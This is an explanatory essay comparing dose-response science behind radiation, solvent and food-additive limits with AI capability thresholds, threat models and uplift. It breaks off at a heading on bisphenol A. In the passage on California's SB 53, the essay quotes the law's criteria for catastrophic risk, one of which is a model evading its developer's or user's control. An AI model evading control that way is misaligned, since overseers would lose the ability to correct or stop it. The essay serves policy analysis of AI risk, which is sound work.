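# Do AI threat models offer anything like the dose-response science behind hazard limits?

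## What a hazard limit is made of, and what would correspond to it in AI

An exposure limit is the largest amount of a hazardous agent that a regulator allows people to encounter, such as the radiation a nuclear plant worker may receive in a year, the solvent vapour allowed in a workshop's air, or the amount of a sweetener allowed in a day's food. Regulators base such limits on a dose-response relationship, which is how the frequency or severity of a harm has been measured to vary with the amount of exposure.

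AI has begun to acquire limits too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. It is much less clear what these limits are based on. Does anything like a dose-response relationship connect an AI system's abilities with harm? If not, could a body of experts still set a limit it could defend?

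### The parts of a limit

A hazard limit needs a unit of dose, such as milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day, a definition of the harm, such as liver disease, and a curve showing how the harm changes with the dose. Studies use large doses and most people receive small ones, so someone has to extrapolate from the curve to the smaller doses and then leave a margin for whatever the studies could not show. Finally, someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

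The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers the middle of this process in two steps. Under its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), assessors first find a point of departure, the study dose from which they will calculate the limit, and then extrapolate from it to human exposure.

To test a hypothetical solvent, a laboratory gives it to rats in their drinking water for two years. Four groups of 50 rats each receive a different dose, and a fifth group of 50 drinks plain water. At the end, a pathologist counts the rats with liver disease in each group.

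| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Rats with liver disease, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 300 | 33 |

The counts and doses are measured, but someone first had to judge that liver disease was the harm to count and that rats could stand in for people. Under EPA's guidance, experts also decide, separately from the statistics, how large a change in health is adverse.

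The older way to set a limit starts from the highest dose at which the study found no harm, here 30 mg per kg per day. The agency divides this point of departure by an uncertainty factor, which allows for what the study could not show. A factor of 100 is a judgement about how much to allow for the differences between rats and people and among people. It gives a limit of 0.3 mg per kg per day, or 21 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg.

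Finding no illness among 50 rats at 30 mg does not prove that 30 mg is harmless. EPA calculates that when none of 50 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 20 animals the figure is 17%, and with 10 it is 31%. Because smaller studies are worse at finding harm, they tend to produce a higher point of departure and therefore a laxer limit.

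Partly for this reason EPA prefers to fit a curve through all the groups. One that suits the invented counts has the risk growing, at low doses, with the square of the dose *d*:

$$P(d) = 1 - e^{-0.000012\,d^2}$$

This predicts about 6 ill rats at 100 mg and 33 at 300 mg, and it reaches a 10% risk of illness at about 94 mg. The assessor can use that dose as a point of departure, but EPA recommends using the lower end of its confidence interval. The choice of 10% is one more judgement. Most animal studies of cancer can't detect a response much smaller than that, and EPA asks assessors to always report the dose for a 10% response, but it does not prescribe 10% as the default for setting limits.

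Nothing in the solvent's biology requires the curve to be a square. Without a biological model, dose-response modelling is, in EPA's words, "largely a curve-fitting exercise". The choice of curve hardly matters between 100 and 300 mg, where the data constrain it, but it matters a great deal at the doses people would actually receive. At 0.3 mg, the squared curve gives a rat a risk of about one in a million. A straight line from the 10% point down to zero (the linear no-threshold model that radiation protection assumes for cancer) gives about one in 3,000. These risks differ by a factor of roughly 300, yet the zeros in the table are compatible with both curves. Telling the curves apart by experiment at that dose would take something like ten thousand rats in a single group.

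So the extrapolation is also a judgement, though biology can inform it. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a different sort of judgement, because data on how many rats fell ill cannot inform it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work out whether an aircraft meets that limit, but they cannot derive the limit from the aircraft.

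### The vocabulary on the AI side

People who assess the dangers of AI usually start from a threat model, a description of the steps by which an AI capability could lead to a specified harm. In a threat model for biological weapons, a person with a motive and little training might get help from an AI system with planning and laboratory work, then release a pathogen. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the purpose of threat modeling is to learn which capabilities would significantly increase the risk of severe harm, and which safeguards would then help most.

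A developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or authority requires added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or government will accept. The aviation rule is a risk threshold that specifies a probability and an outcome, but not how the aircraft works.

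Developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum says this is because capability is easier to measure than risk, since advanced AI lacks the record of past failures that aviation can learn from and may fail in new ways. The Forum also concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), for an ability or harm that nobody can measure directly. People disagree about whether risk thresholds would be better despite the difficulty of measuring risk.

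The remaining term is uplift, or how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses this comparison to define a capability threshold as the point where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools".

Measuring uplift therefore requires a control group, like the 50 rats that drank plain water in the invented laboratory, and the choice of control matters a lot. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. A developer that compares each model only with the last can find a small increase every time while the total keeps growing. Controls may also become scarce. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop with 22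 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to use AI so routinely that good data on unassisted attacks will be hard to find. They say trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate uplift.

### What could play the part of dose and response

Computing power has the best-defined unit of any candidate for dose. Anyone with the training records can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ of them. But the count doesn't track danger closely. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less computing power than people once thought necessary, and that some very large models may have only benign abilities.

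A benchmark score is closer to what a system can do, and it is a number, but it is not obviously a quantity in the way a milligram is. Twice the milligrams means twice the solvent, but a score of 80% on a test does not mean twice the ability of a score of 40%, and ability can keep rising after the score reaches 100%. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as useful signs that a capability exists, but poor measures of how likely or how consequential its use would be. A capability level ("can guide a novice through this procedure") describes the ability directly, but levels are categories, which can be ordered without any fixed distance between them.

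A developer can also count the users who have access to a model, at least until it releases the model for download. Toxicologists distinguish a substance's potency from the amount people take in, and in those terms capability looks like potency and access looks like exposure. A model available only to its developer's staff has the same benchmark scores as an identical public model, but far fewer people could misuse it.

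*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes both into account. For misuse it proposes to set thresholds by expected harm, which it estimates from the capability of the model together with the conditions of its release. In its simplest form:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm done by a success

In this approach, the benchmark score is an input. Someone has to work out how a higher score changes each factor, and that mapping is the scheme's closest equivalent to the toxicologist's dose-response curve.

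The response could be measured in attacks, deaths or financial losses. All three can be counted, but it is often hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an attack. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record any contribution by AI. Where the harm is too rare or too severe to wait for, researchers can measure an earlier step, such as whether novices complete a laboratory task more often with AI help than without it. Toxicologists do something similar when they model early changes that they believe lead to cancer, rather than the tumours themselves. In both fields, inferring the final harm from the early step requires a further judgement.

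Once the rat has swallowed the solvent, the harm depends only on physiology. Whether an AI capability leads to a death depends on people who decide whether to attempt an attack and on others who try to stop them. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves, since harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

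### The harm that the laws define

Legislators have settled one part of a limit, the definition of the harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or release of a frontier model (one above the computing line) will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage and losses of more than one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of the following, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

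- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (any broadly trained, general-purpose model, whether or not it is above the computing line). That exclusion amounts to a rough baseline for uplift. The definition's only references to probability are the words "foreseeable" and "material", and the law leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for the capabilities that could pose such a risk.

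The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has a nearly identical definition, with the same thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 set the first threshold at 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state changed it in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* records. An earlier draft of California's bill had set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois adopted a virtually identical definition in 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

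*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as reserving the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The thresholds of fifty people and thousands reflect different opinions about which disasters the rules are for, much as toxicologists might differ over whether to count any liver damage or only fatal cases. A developer can't determine from either figure how capable a model may be before such a disaster becomes likely.

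### Six questions for every case

The parts of a limit suggest six questions to ask about any hazard. The solvent can answer them first.

1. **Is there a unit of dose?** Yes: milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.
2. **Has anyone observed the harm?** In 39 rats, and in no human being.
3. **Has anyone measured the relation at several doses?** At four, with a control group, though only two of the doses made any animal ill.
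4. **How far does the limit extrapolate?** A hundredfold below the highest dose without observed harm, and from one species to another.
5. **Does the relation stay the same over time?** Presumably. The solvent will be no stronger next year, and livers do not change their defences in response to a published study. AI systems do improve from one evaluation to the next, while attackers and defenders adapt to them and to each other.
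6. **Who decided what risk is acceptable?** The agency that chose to divide by 100. It never had to name a probability.

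## Radiation: a measured curve and a disputed low end

Unlike the invented solvent, ionizing radiation has harms that researchers have measured in people. Absorbed dose is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. The sievert adjusts that amount for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. For gamma rays spread evenly over the body, a milligray (mGy) and a millisievert (mSv) are roughly interchangeable. American regulators mostly use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources, according to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026).

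A large dose of radiation kills cells. If enough of them die, the skin burns or the hair falls out, and a larger dose makes the injury worse. Specialists call these injuries tissue effects. Each has a threshold dose, below which too few cells die to do noticeable damage, and researchers can find it by observation or experiment. A regulator can set a limit somewhat below the threshold and be confident that nobody who stays within it will suffer the injury. The US limit on dose to the skin works this way.

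Cancer is different because a higher dose makes it more likely but no more severe, and nobody has established a threshold dose for it. This distinction is central to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that has reopened an old argument about how to limit a risk that may exist at even the lowest doses. The NRC regulates the country's civilian reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material.

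Some harms are hard to classify. Clouding of the eye's lens was long a standard example of a tissue effect, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations shape the rules in most countries, now puts the threshold dose for it at about 500 mGy. But some research suggests that vision-impairing cataracts behave more like cancer. The NRC proposes to remove cataracts from its list of examples of tissue effects. It would keep its limit for the lens at 150 mSv a year, although an American advisory council recommended 50 mSv in 2016.

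### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Much of what scientists know about how cancer risk changes with radiation dose comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the two atomic bombings since 1950. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that the study has 120,321 members, including a comparison group who were in neither city when the bombs fell. Researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of the members. At the end of 2020, 21% of members were still alive, at an average age of 83.

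None of the survivors wore a dosimeter, so researchers had to reconstruct the doses. They asked people where they had been, whether they were indoors, how far they were from a window and whether they were sitting or standing. At the Nevada nuclear test site, other researchers measured how much radiation a Japanese-style wooden house would block. Researchers used this information to calculate a dose for each organ, and they have revised the calculations several times. Even in the best human study, the dose is therefore an estimate. It leaves out radiation from fallout, though Kamiya and colleagues think the omission makes little difference.

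The members' doses varied widely enough for researchers to compare the frequency of cancer at many levels of exposure. About 80% received less than 100 mGy, and 2% received 1,000 mGy or more. Leukaemia increased first, starting about two years after the bombings and peaking after six to eight. Solid cancers (tumours of the lung, stomach, breast and so on) began to increase after about ten years. At a dose of 1,000 mGy, the risk of dying from a solid cancer is 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, and the risk of dying from leukaemia is four times as high, according to *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* (2017).

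A straight line has generally fitted the results well for solid cancers taken together, but leukaemia risk rises faster than the dose. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* (Wakeford and Laurier, 2025) describes a 2017 analysis of new solid cancer cases in which the line was straight for women but curved upward for men. A later analysis of solid cancer deaths found signs of a curve in both sexes. As with the solvent, an upward curve would mean that a straight line overstates the risk at low doses. Kamiya and colleagues suspect that the curve may come from grouping cancers that respond differently to radiation.

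The ICRP, in a summary quoted by the NRC, says that deaths from solid cancer are proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance variation in the ordinary cancer rate and small, uncontrollable biases make any cancers added by radiation increasingly hard to detect.

People still disagree about the lowest dose at which a raised risk can be detected. Wakeford and Laurier report that the 2017 analysis detected one using only the survivors who had received between 0 and 100 mGy. But the result looks weaker when analysts divide the survivors into narrow dose bands. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) describes an analysis in which the increase among women was statistically significant from 125 to 175 mGy but not from 20 to 125, and the increase among men was not significant in any band below 300. These findings are compatible, because a slope fitted to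 data from tens of thousands of people can be detectable even when no single dose band contains enough cancers to show a clear increase.

### Extending the line to zero

The international limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, a hundredth of the dose below which the data from atomic-bomb survivors become unclear. Regulators estimate the risk at such low doses with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the added risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero, so a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk.

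The atomic bomb survivors received their doses in seconds, while a nuclear worker accumulates a dose over decades, and cells may repair slow damage better than sudden damage. Specialists therefore divide the slope of the line by a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor. According to Wakeford and Laurier, a United Nations scientific committee estimated in 1988 that the lifetime risk of fatal cancer was 4% to 11% per sievert, and thought this should be divided by between 2 and 10 for low or slow doses. The ICRP chose a factor of 2 and arrived at about 5% per sievert. The NRC, which uses the same 5%, describes the choice of factor as a matter of scientific judgement.

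With that coefficient, anyone can work out the risk from a lifetime at the public limit:

$$1\ \text{mSv per year} \times 70\ \text{years} = 70\ \text{mSv} = 0.07\ \text{Sv}$$

$$0.07\ \text{Sv} \times 5\%\ \text{per Sv} = 0.35\%$$

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so exposure at the limit would raise a person's risk from 20% to 20.35%. Among 10,000 people, the model predicts 35 deaths on top of about 2,000. Without the correction for slow doses, the coefficient would be nearer 10% and the number of extra deaths nearer 70. If there were a threshold dose that nobody in the group exceeded, there would be no extra deaths. Almost no one receives as much as the limit from a nuclear site. EPA studied air emissions from 412 licensed facilities and found that most gave doses of no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none gave more than 0.1.

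### Why a bigger study won't settle it

Researchers could not simply count the 35 deaths, because they would have to detect them as an excess over the cancer deaths that occur without exposure. Suppose they follow two groups of equal size, one exposed and one not, until everyone has died, and want an 80% chance of detecting the extra cancers at the usual level of statistical significance. If 20% of the unexposed group die of solid cancer and radiation adds 5% per sievert, a standard calculation gives the number of people they would need.

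| Total dose | Risk added to the 20% baseline | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 5 points | about 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5 points | about 100,000 |
| 70 mSv (a lifetime at the public limit) | 0.35 points | about 200,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05 points | about 10 million |
| 1 mSv | 0.005 points | about 1 billion |

A dose ten times smaller requires a study a hundred times larger. The table also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the groups are identical in every other way. If slightly more people smoked in one group than in the other, the resulting difference could easily exceed 0.35 points, and a larger study would measure that difference more precisely without removing it.

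Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used a calculation like this one in a 1972 article, "Science and Trans-Science". He used the term trans-science for questions that people can ask in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His leading example was the effect of low doses of radiation. In mice, about 30 roentgens of X-rays (roughly 300 mSv) doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is linear, 1.5 mSv should raise the rate by half a percent. Testing that prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. Weinberg put the chance of very rare reactor accidents in the same category.

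Some answers to a trans-scientific question are still better than others, and biology offers some guidance here. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold dose for cancer could exist only if cells repaired DNA perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. They thought both unlikely. The NRC now adds that repair and other cellular responses complicate a simple straight line. This is a reason to doubt the exact slope at low doses, but it does not establish a safe dose.

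Studying more people can also make the effects of smaller doses measurable. The International Nuclear Workers' Study (INWORKS) combines records of more than 300,000 workers from France, Britain and the United States, most of whom accumulated small doses over many years. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024) summarizes its results, which include an estimated 52% increase in the rate of death from solid cancer per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). Leaving out lung cancer, to check whether smoking might explain the increase, lowers the estimate to 46% (18% to 76%). For leukaemia, excluding one chronic type, the estimated increase is 268% per gray.

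The figure for solid cancers is very close to the 50% increase among the bomb survivors at the same dose, even though the workers were exposed slowly. If slow exposure halved the risk, the increase would be about 25%, which is just outside the workers' interval. This is some evidence that the correction factor lowers the risk estimate too much, but the comparison is rough because the two populations differ in age, sex and ordinary cancer rates. *Worker studies and their interpretation* (Richardson, Laurier and colleagues, 2025) replies to a critic who finds some of these studies hard to interpret because the estimated risk varies between groups of workers. A separate American project, the Million Person Study, is still under way. According to *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026), the results of both projects so far support a linear relation for some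 cancers even at low doses.

### Limits came before the curve

Specialists set radiation limits long before they had any of this evidence. In the 1920s, physicists looked at the doses received by staff in well-run X-ray departments who had no visible injuries, and judged that a fraction of the dose that reddens skin was safe. By 1934 an international committee had adopted a "tolerance dose" of 0.2 roentgens a day, which it thought a person could receive indefinitely without harm. Its American counterpart chose 0.1. Wakeford and Laurier explain that the international committee was then concerned only with tissue effects.

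This is probably the closest precedent in radiation protection for today's AI thresholds. A group of experts used experience and judgement to set a limit that would prevent the injuries they could see. It was much better than no limit, but 0.2 roentgens a day comes to about 500 mSv in a working year, 25 times the present international limit. The committee had no way to allow for cancers that would take decades to appear.

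The ICRP, which grew out of that committee, adopted what is now called the linear no-threshold model in 1965, largely because of early results from the bomb survivors. In 1977 it estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. By 1990, after longer follow-up and a revision of the survivors' doses, it had raised the estimate to about 5%. Because of this improved measurement, it then cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

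The NRC's rules, last substantially revised in 1991, still allow a worker 50 mSv every year. Over five years, that is two and a half times what the ICRP recommends. In 2012 the NRC's staff proposed preparing the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The Department of Energy uses 20 mSv, according to Scientific American. For members of the public, the NRC and the ICRP agree on 1 mSv a year. Both bodies rely on data from the same survivors, so their disagreement over workers isn't mainly about the curve.

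In 1991, the NRC acknowledged that its decision rested partly on policy judgment. It said that the existence of effects at very low doses, and their proportionality to dose, were "not firmly established". It adopted the linear model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold dose. It chose the worker limit so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of dying on the job in industries without radiation. That comparison gives the limit a rationale that people can dispute, but no cancer study could show that it is the right comparison.

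### The 2026 proposal

If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to go below the limit where one can do so cheaply. For this reason, the NRC has since the 1970s also required licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when those doses are already within the limit.

Opponents have attacked both ALARA and the linear model for years. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its standards on the model. They also asked it to double the worker limit and argued that small doses of radiation are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

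In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order required the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, which it described as lacking a "sound scientific basis" (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). It also required the agency to consider "determinate" limits. Under a determinate limit for cancer, a dose below the limit would count as safe and require no further action.

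On July 1, 2026, the NRC announced that no alternative to the linear dose-response model had enough scientific support for use in regulation, and that the linear model remained the most appropriate basis for radiation protection. It also concluded that scientific evidence does not currently support a "go/no-go" system built on determinate limits. There is no consensus on a threshold dose for cancer. The NRC cites a 2020 review which concluded that the threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. These findings are more persuasive because the agency was under orders to look for an alternative to the linear model.

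The NRC nevertheless proposed to drop ALARA. It would keep the basic annual dose limits for workers and the public, and specific doses below those limits would trigger specific duties. The NRC calls this a graded approach.

| Expected dose in a year | What a licensee would do |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
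| Worker, above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |
| Member of the public, below 0.25 mSv | No analysis needed |
| Member of the public, 0.25 to 1 mSv | Compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit |

The duties to train and monitor workers already exist. According to Nuclear News, a new procedure would let workers receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit. Licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case. The NRC would also raise a separate constraint on radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. It calculates that 70 years of exposure at the old level would cause about 0.04 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with about 0.09 at the new level.

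To compare costs and benefits, the NRC offers a figure of $5,200 per person-rem. Reducing the doses of ten workers by 1 mSv each saves one person-rem, so a shield that did this would be worth buying if it cost less than $5,200. The NRC derived the figure by multiplying the value it places on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the figure implies a value of roughly $10 million per death. The calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, and without that assumption the NRC could not price a saving of 1 mSv. The agency thus uses the linear model to decide when a precaution is worth its cost, but cites the model's weakness at low doses as a reason to stop asking for precautions without a fixed end point.

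The NRC's case is mostly about how people have applied ALARA. It says that the word "reasonably" has lost its force, that inspectors and licensees have come to expect any available reduction in dose, and that companies spend very different sums to avoid the same exposure. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying it was "just removing the ambiguity". Some specialists outside the agency partly agree. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Scientific American that in practice people had simply driven doses as low as possible.

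Caffrey was much less convinced that the change would help get reactors built. The NRC expects the change to save the industry $9.53 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, thinks even that saving could vanish if workers asked for more pay to accept higher doses. He considers the response to the order generally consistent with current science but complains that the NRC left out key studies that support the linear model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for changing how the model or ALARA is used.

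The most serious objection concerns what would happen to actual doses. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, and a leader of the INWORKS research, told Scientific American that under the linear model, a career spent at the annual limit of 50 mSv would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. The NRC's coefficient of 5% per sievert, which counts only deaths, gives an increase of about 11 points for 45 years at the limit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration treats an exposure that kills one worker in 1,000 as a significant risk, and by the NRC's coefficient a worker reaches that level after a career total of 20 mSv.

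Strictly, this is an argument against the limit, which the proposal doesn't change. But ALARA is partly why so few workers come near the limit, and the NRC acknowledges that applying it has generally kept doses low. If the agency removes that pressure, workers' protection will depend more on the limit, which was never set at a level where the predicted risk is negligible. The agency says its remaining rules and the industry's own practices will keep doses from creeping up. Bahadori doubts this for the public, because current releases are well below the 0.25 mSv at which a licensee would have to start considering costs and benefits.

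Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports moving to a graded approach but would give workers individual dosimeters from 1 mSv a year instead of 5. Martinez told Nuclear News that it makes little sense to let people exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. ALARA had been criticized as too subjective, but Martinez was not convinced that some of the changes "aren't just a different type of subjectivity". The new trigger doses are easier to enforce than a duty to be reasonable, but someone still had to choose them, and the survivors' data do not distinguish 0.25 mSv from 0.2 or 0.5.

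The public had until August 31 to comment. In late July the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months", and the change was still pending on August 27 (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). The agency has since completed other rules under the same executive order. One makes it easier to license reactor designs that other departments have already authorized (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, 2026). Another narrows the work of the NRC's independent committee on reactor safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, November 12, 2026). The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule by early December, so for now ALARA remains in force for the facilities it regulates. The Department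 of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, dropped the principle in 2025 without asking for public comment.

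## Food additives: from animal studies to a daily intake

Regulators want to know how much of a new sweetener is safe before millions of people start eating it, and no event like the atomic bombings has exposed people to it at a wide range of doses. Most of their evidence therefore comes from animals. They use this evidence to set an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. They set a tolerable daily intake in much the same way for chemicals that get into food unintentionally, for instance from packaging.

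The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (WHO), both United Nations agencies, jointly run JECFA, an expert committee on food additives. Food Safety Magazine's *JECFA Concludes Safety of 15 Food Flavorings, Aspartame* lists the four steps of its assessments. The committee identifies the harms a substance can do, works out how they depend on dose, estimates how much of the substance people eat, and compares that amount with the doses relevant to those harms.

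### Finding a starting dose

Toxicologists usually compare several dosed groups of rats or mice with a control group, as in the solvent example. Some studies last most of the animals' lives, and others follow two or three generations to detect effects on fertility and offspring. The traditional point of departure is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the researchers saw no harm.

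The NOAEL for the invented solvent was 30 mg per kg per day. According to the curve fitted to that study, this dose makes about 1% of rats ill, but a group of 50 would show no illness more often than not. A laboratory that tested 40 mg instead would have had nearly a 40% chance of seeing no illness. If it saw none, the final limit would have been a third higher. The NOAEL therefore depends partly on luck and on which doses the laboratory chose.

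The newer method uses a benchmark dose, the dose at which a curve fitted to the data from all the groups predicts a chosen effect, such as illness in 10% of the animals or a 10% change in organ weight. Assessors normally start from the lower end of its confidence interval, so a small or noisy study tends to make the limit stricter.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) prefers the benchmark dose because it uses more of the dose-response data, quantifies the uncertainty in them and gives more consistent results. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reaffirmed this preference.

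### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, recommended a hundredfold margin between the dose that seemed harmless in animals and the amount people could eat. They wanted to allow for differences between rats and people, differences among people, the poorer health of many people compared with laboratory animals, and the many other chemicals people eat at the same time. They had no formula for deriving the number 100 from these concerns, but offered it as a reasonable target, and JECFA and national regulators made it customary.

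Toxicologists later interpreted the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between species multiplied by another 10 for differences among people. They then divided the species factor into 4 for how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues respond to it:

$$100 = \underbrace{4 \times 2.5}_{\text{animals to people}} \times \underbrace{10}_{\text{among people}}$$

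This division lets assessors replace part of the default with a measurement. If they know how quickly mice and people clear a chemical from the blood, they can use the ratio of the two rates instead of the 4. They can also add an extra factor where the evidence is limited.

This method assumes that a threshold dose exists and is designed to set the limit well below it. Unlike the linear model in radiation protection, it doesn't predict how many deaths a limit would allow. For substances that both damage DNA and cause cancer, EFSA instead calculates how far people's intake lies below a point of departure.

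### Aspartame

Aspartame, a sweetener about 200 times as sweet as sugar, has been in diet drinks since the 1980s. EFSA took 4,000 mg per kg per day as the NOAEL in animals and divided it by the customary factor:

$$\frac{4{,}000\ \text{mg/kg per day}}{100} = 40\ \text{mg/kg per day}$$

For someone who weighs 70 kg, that is 2,800 mg a day. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, this person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming they get none from other food.

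*Assessment of Aspartame (E951) Occurrence in Selected Foods and Beverages* reports that JECFA had set the same limit in 1981. *Potential Effects of Low-Calorie Sweeteners on Human Health* reports that the FDA allows 50 mg per kg. Both limits are far below the doses used in the animal studies, so those studies could hardly show which is better.

The starting figure of 4,000 mg is disputed. *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*, a critique of the agency's work, identifies 16 studies with adverse effects at or below that dose and calls the choice of NOAEL unjustifiable. If assessors accepted a study showing harm at 400 mg, the same arithmetic would give a limit below 4 mg. Dividing by 100 can't resolve this disagreement about which studies to believe.

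In July 2023, two bodies linked to the WHO published their conclusions about aspartame on the same day. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kg of body weight. IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), a joint press release, reports both conclusions.

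FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023), a notice from Ireland's food safety authority, explains that IARC assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk from its use in food. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, and the risk it poses also depends on how much of it people encounter and how likely the harm is at that dose.

IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, so its top group contains tobacco smoke, processed meat and ionizing radiation, which differ greatly in how many cancers they cause. Aspartame is two categories lower because IARC found the evidence limited. That classification is compatible with JECFA's conclusion that the evidence gave no good reason to change the daily intake limit.

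A test that shows an AI model can help with a dangerous task likewise identifies a hazard, but it doesn't show how often anyone will use the model to do harm.

### Bisphenol A: one chemical, four limits

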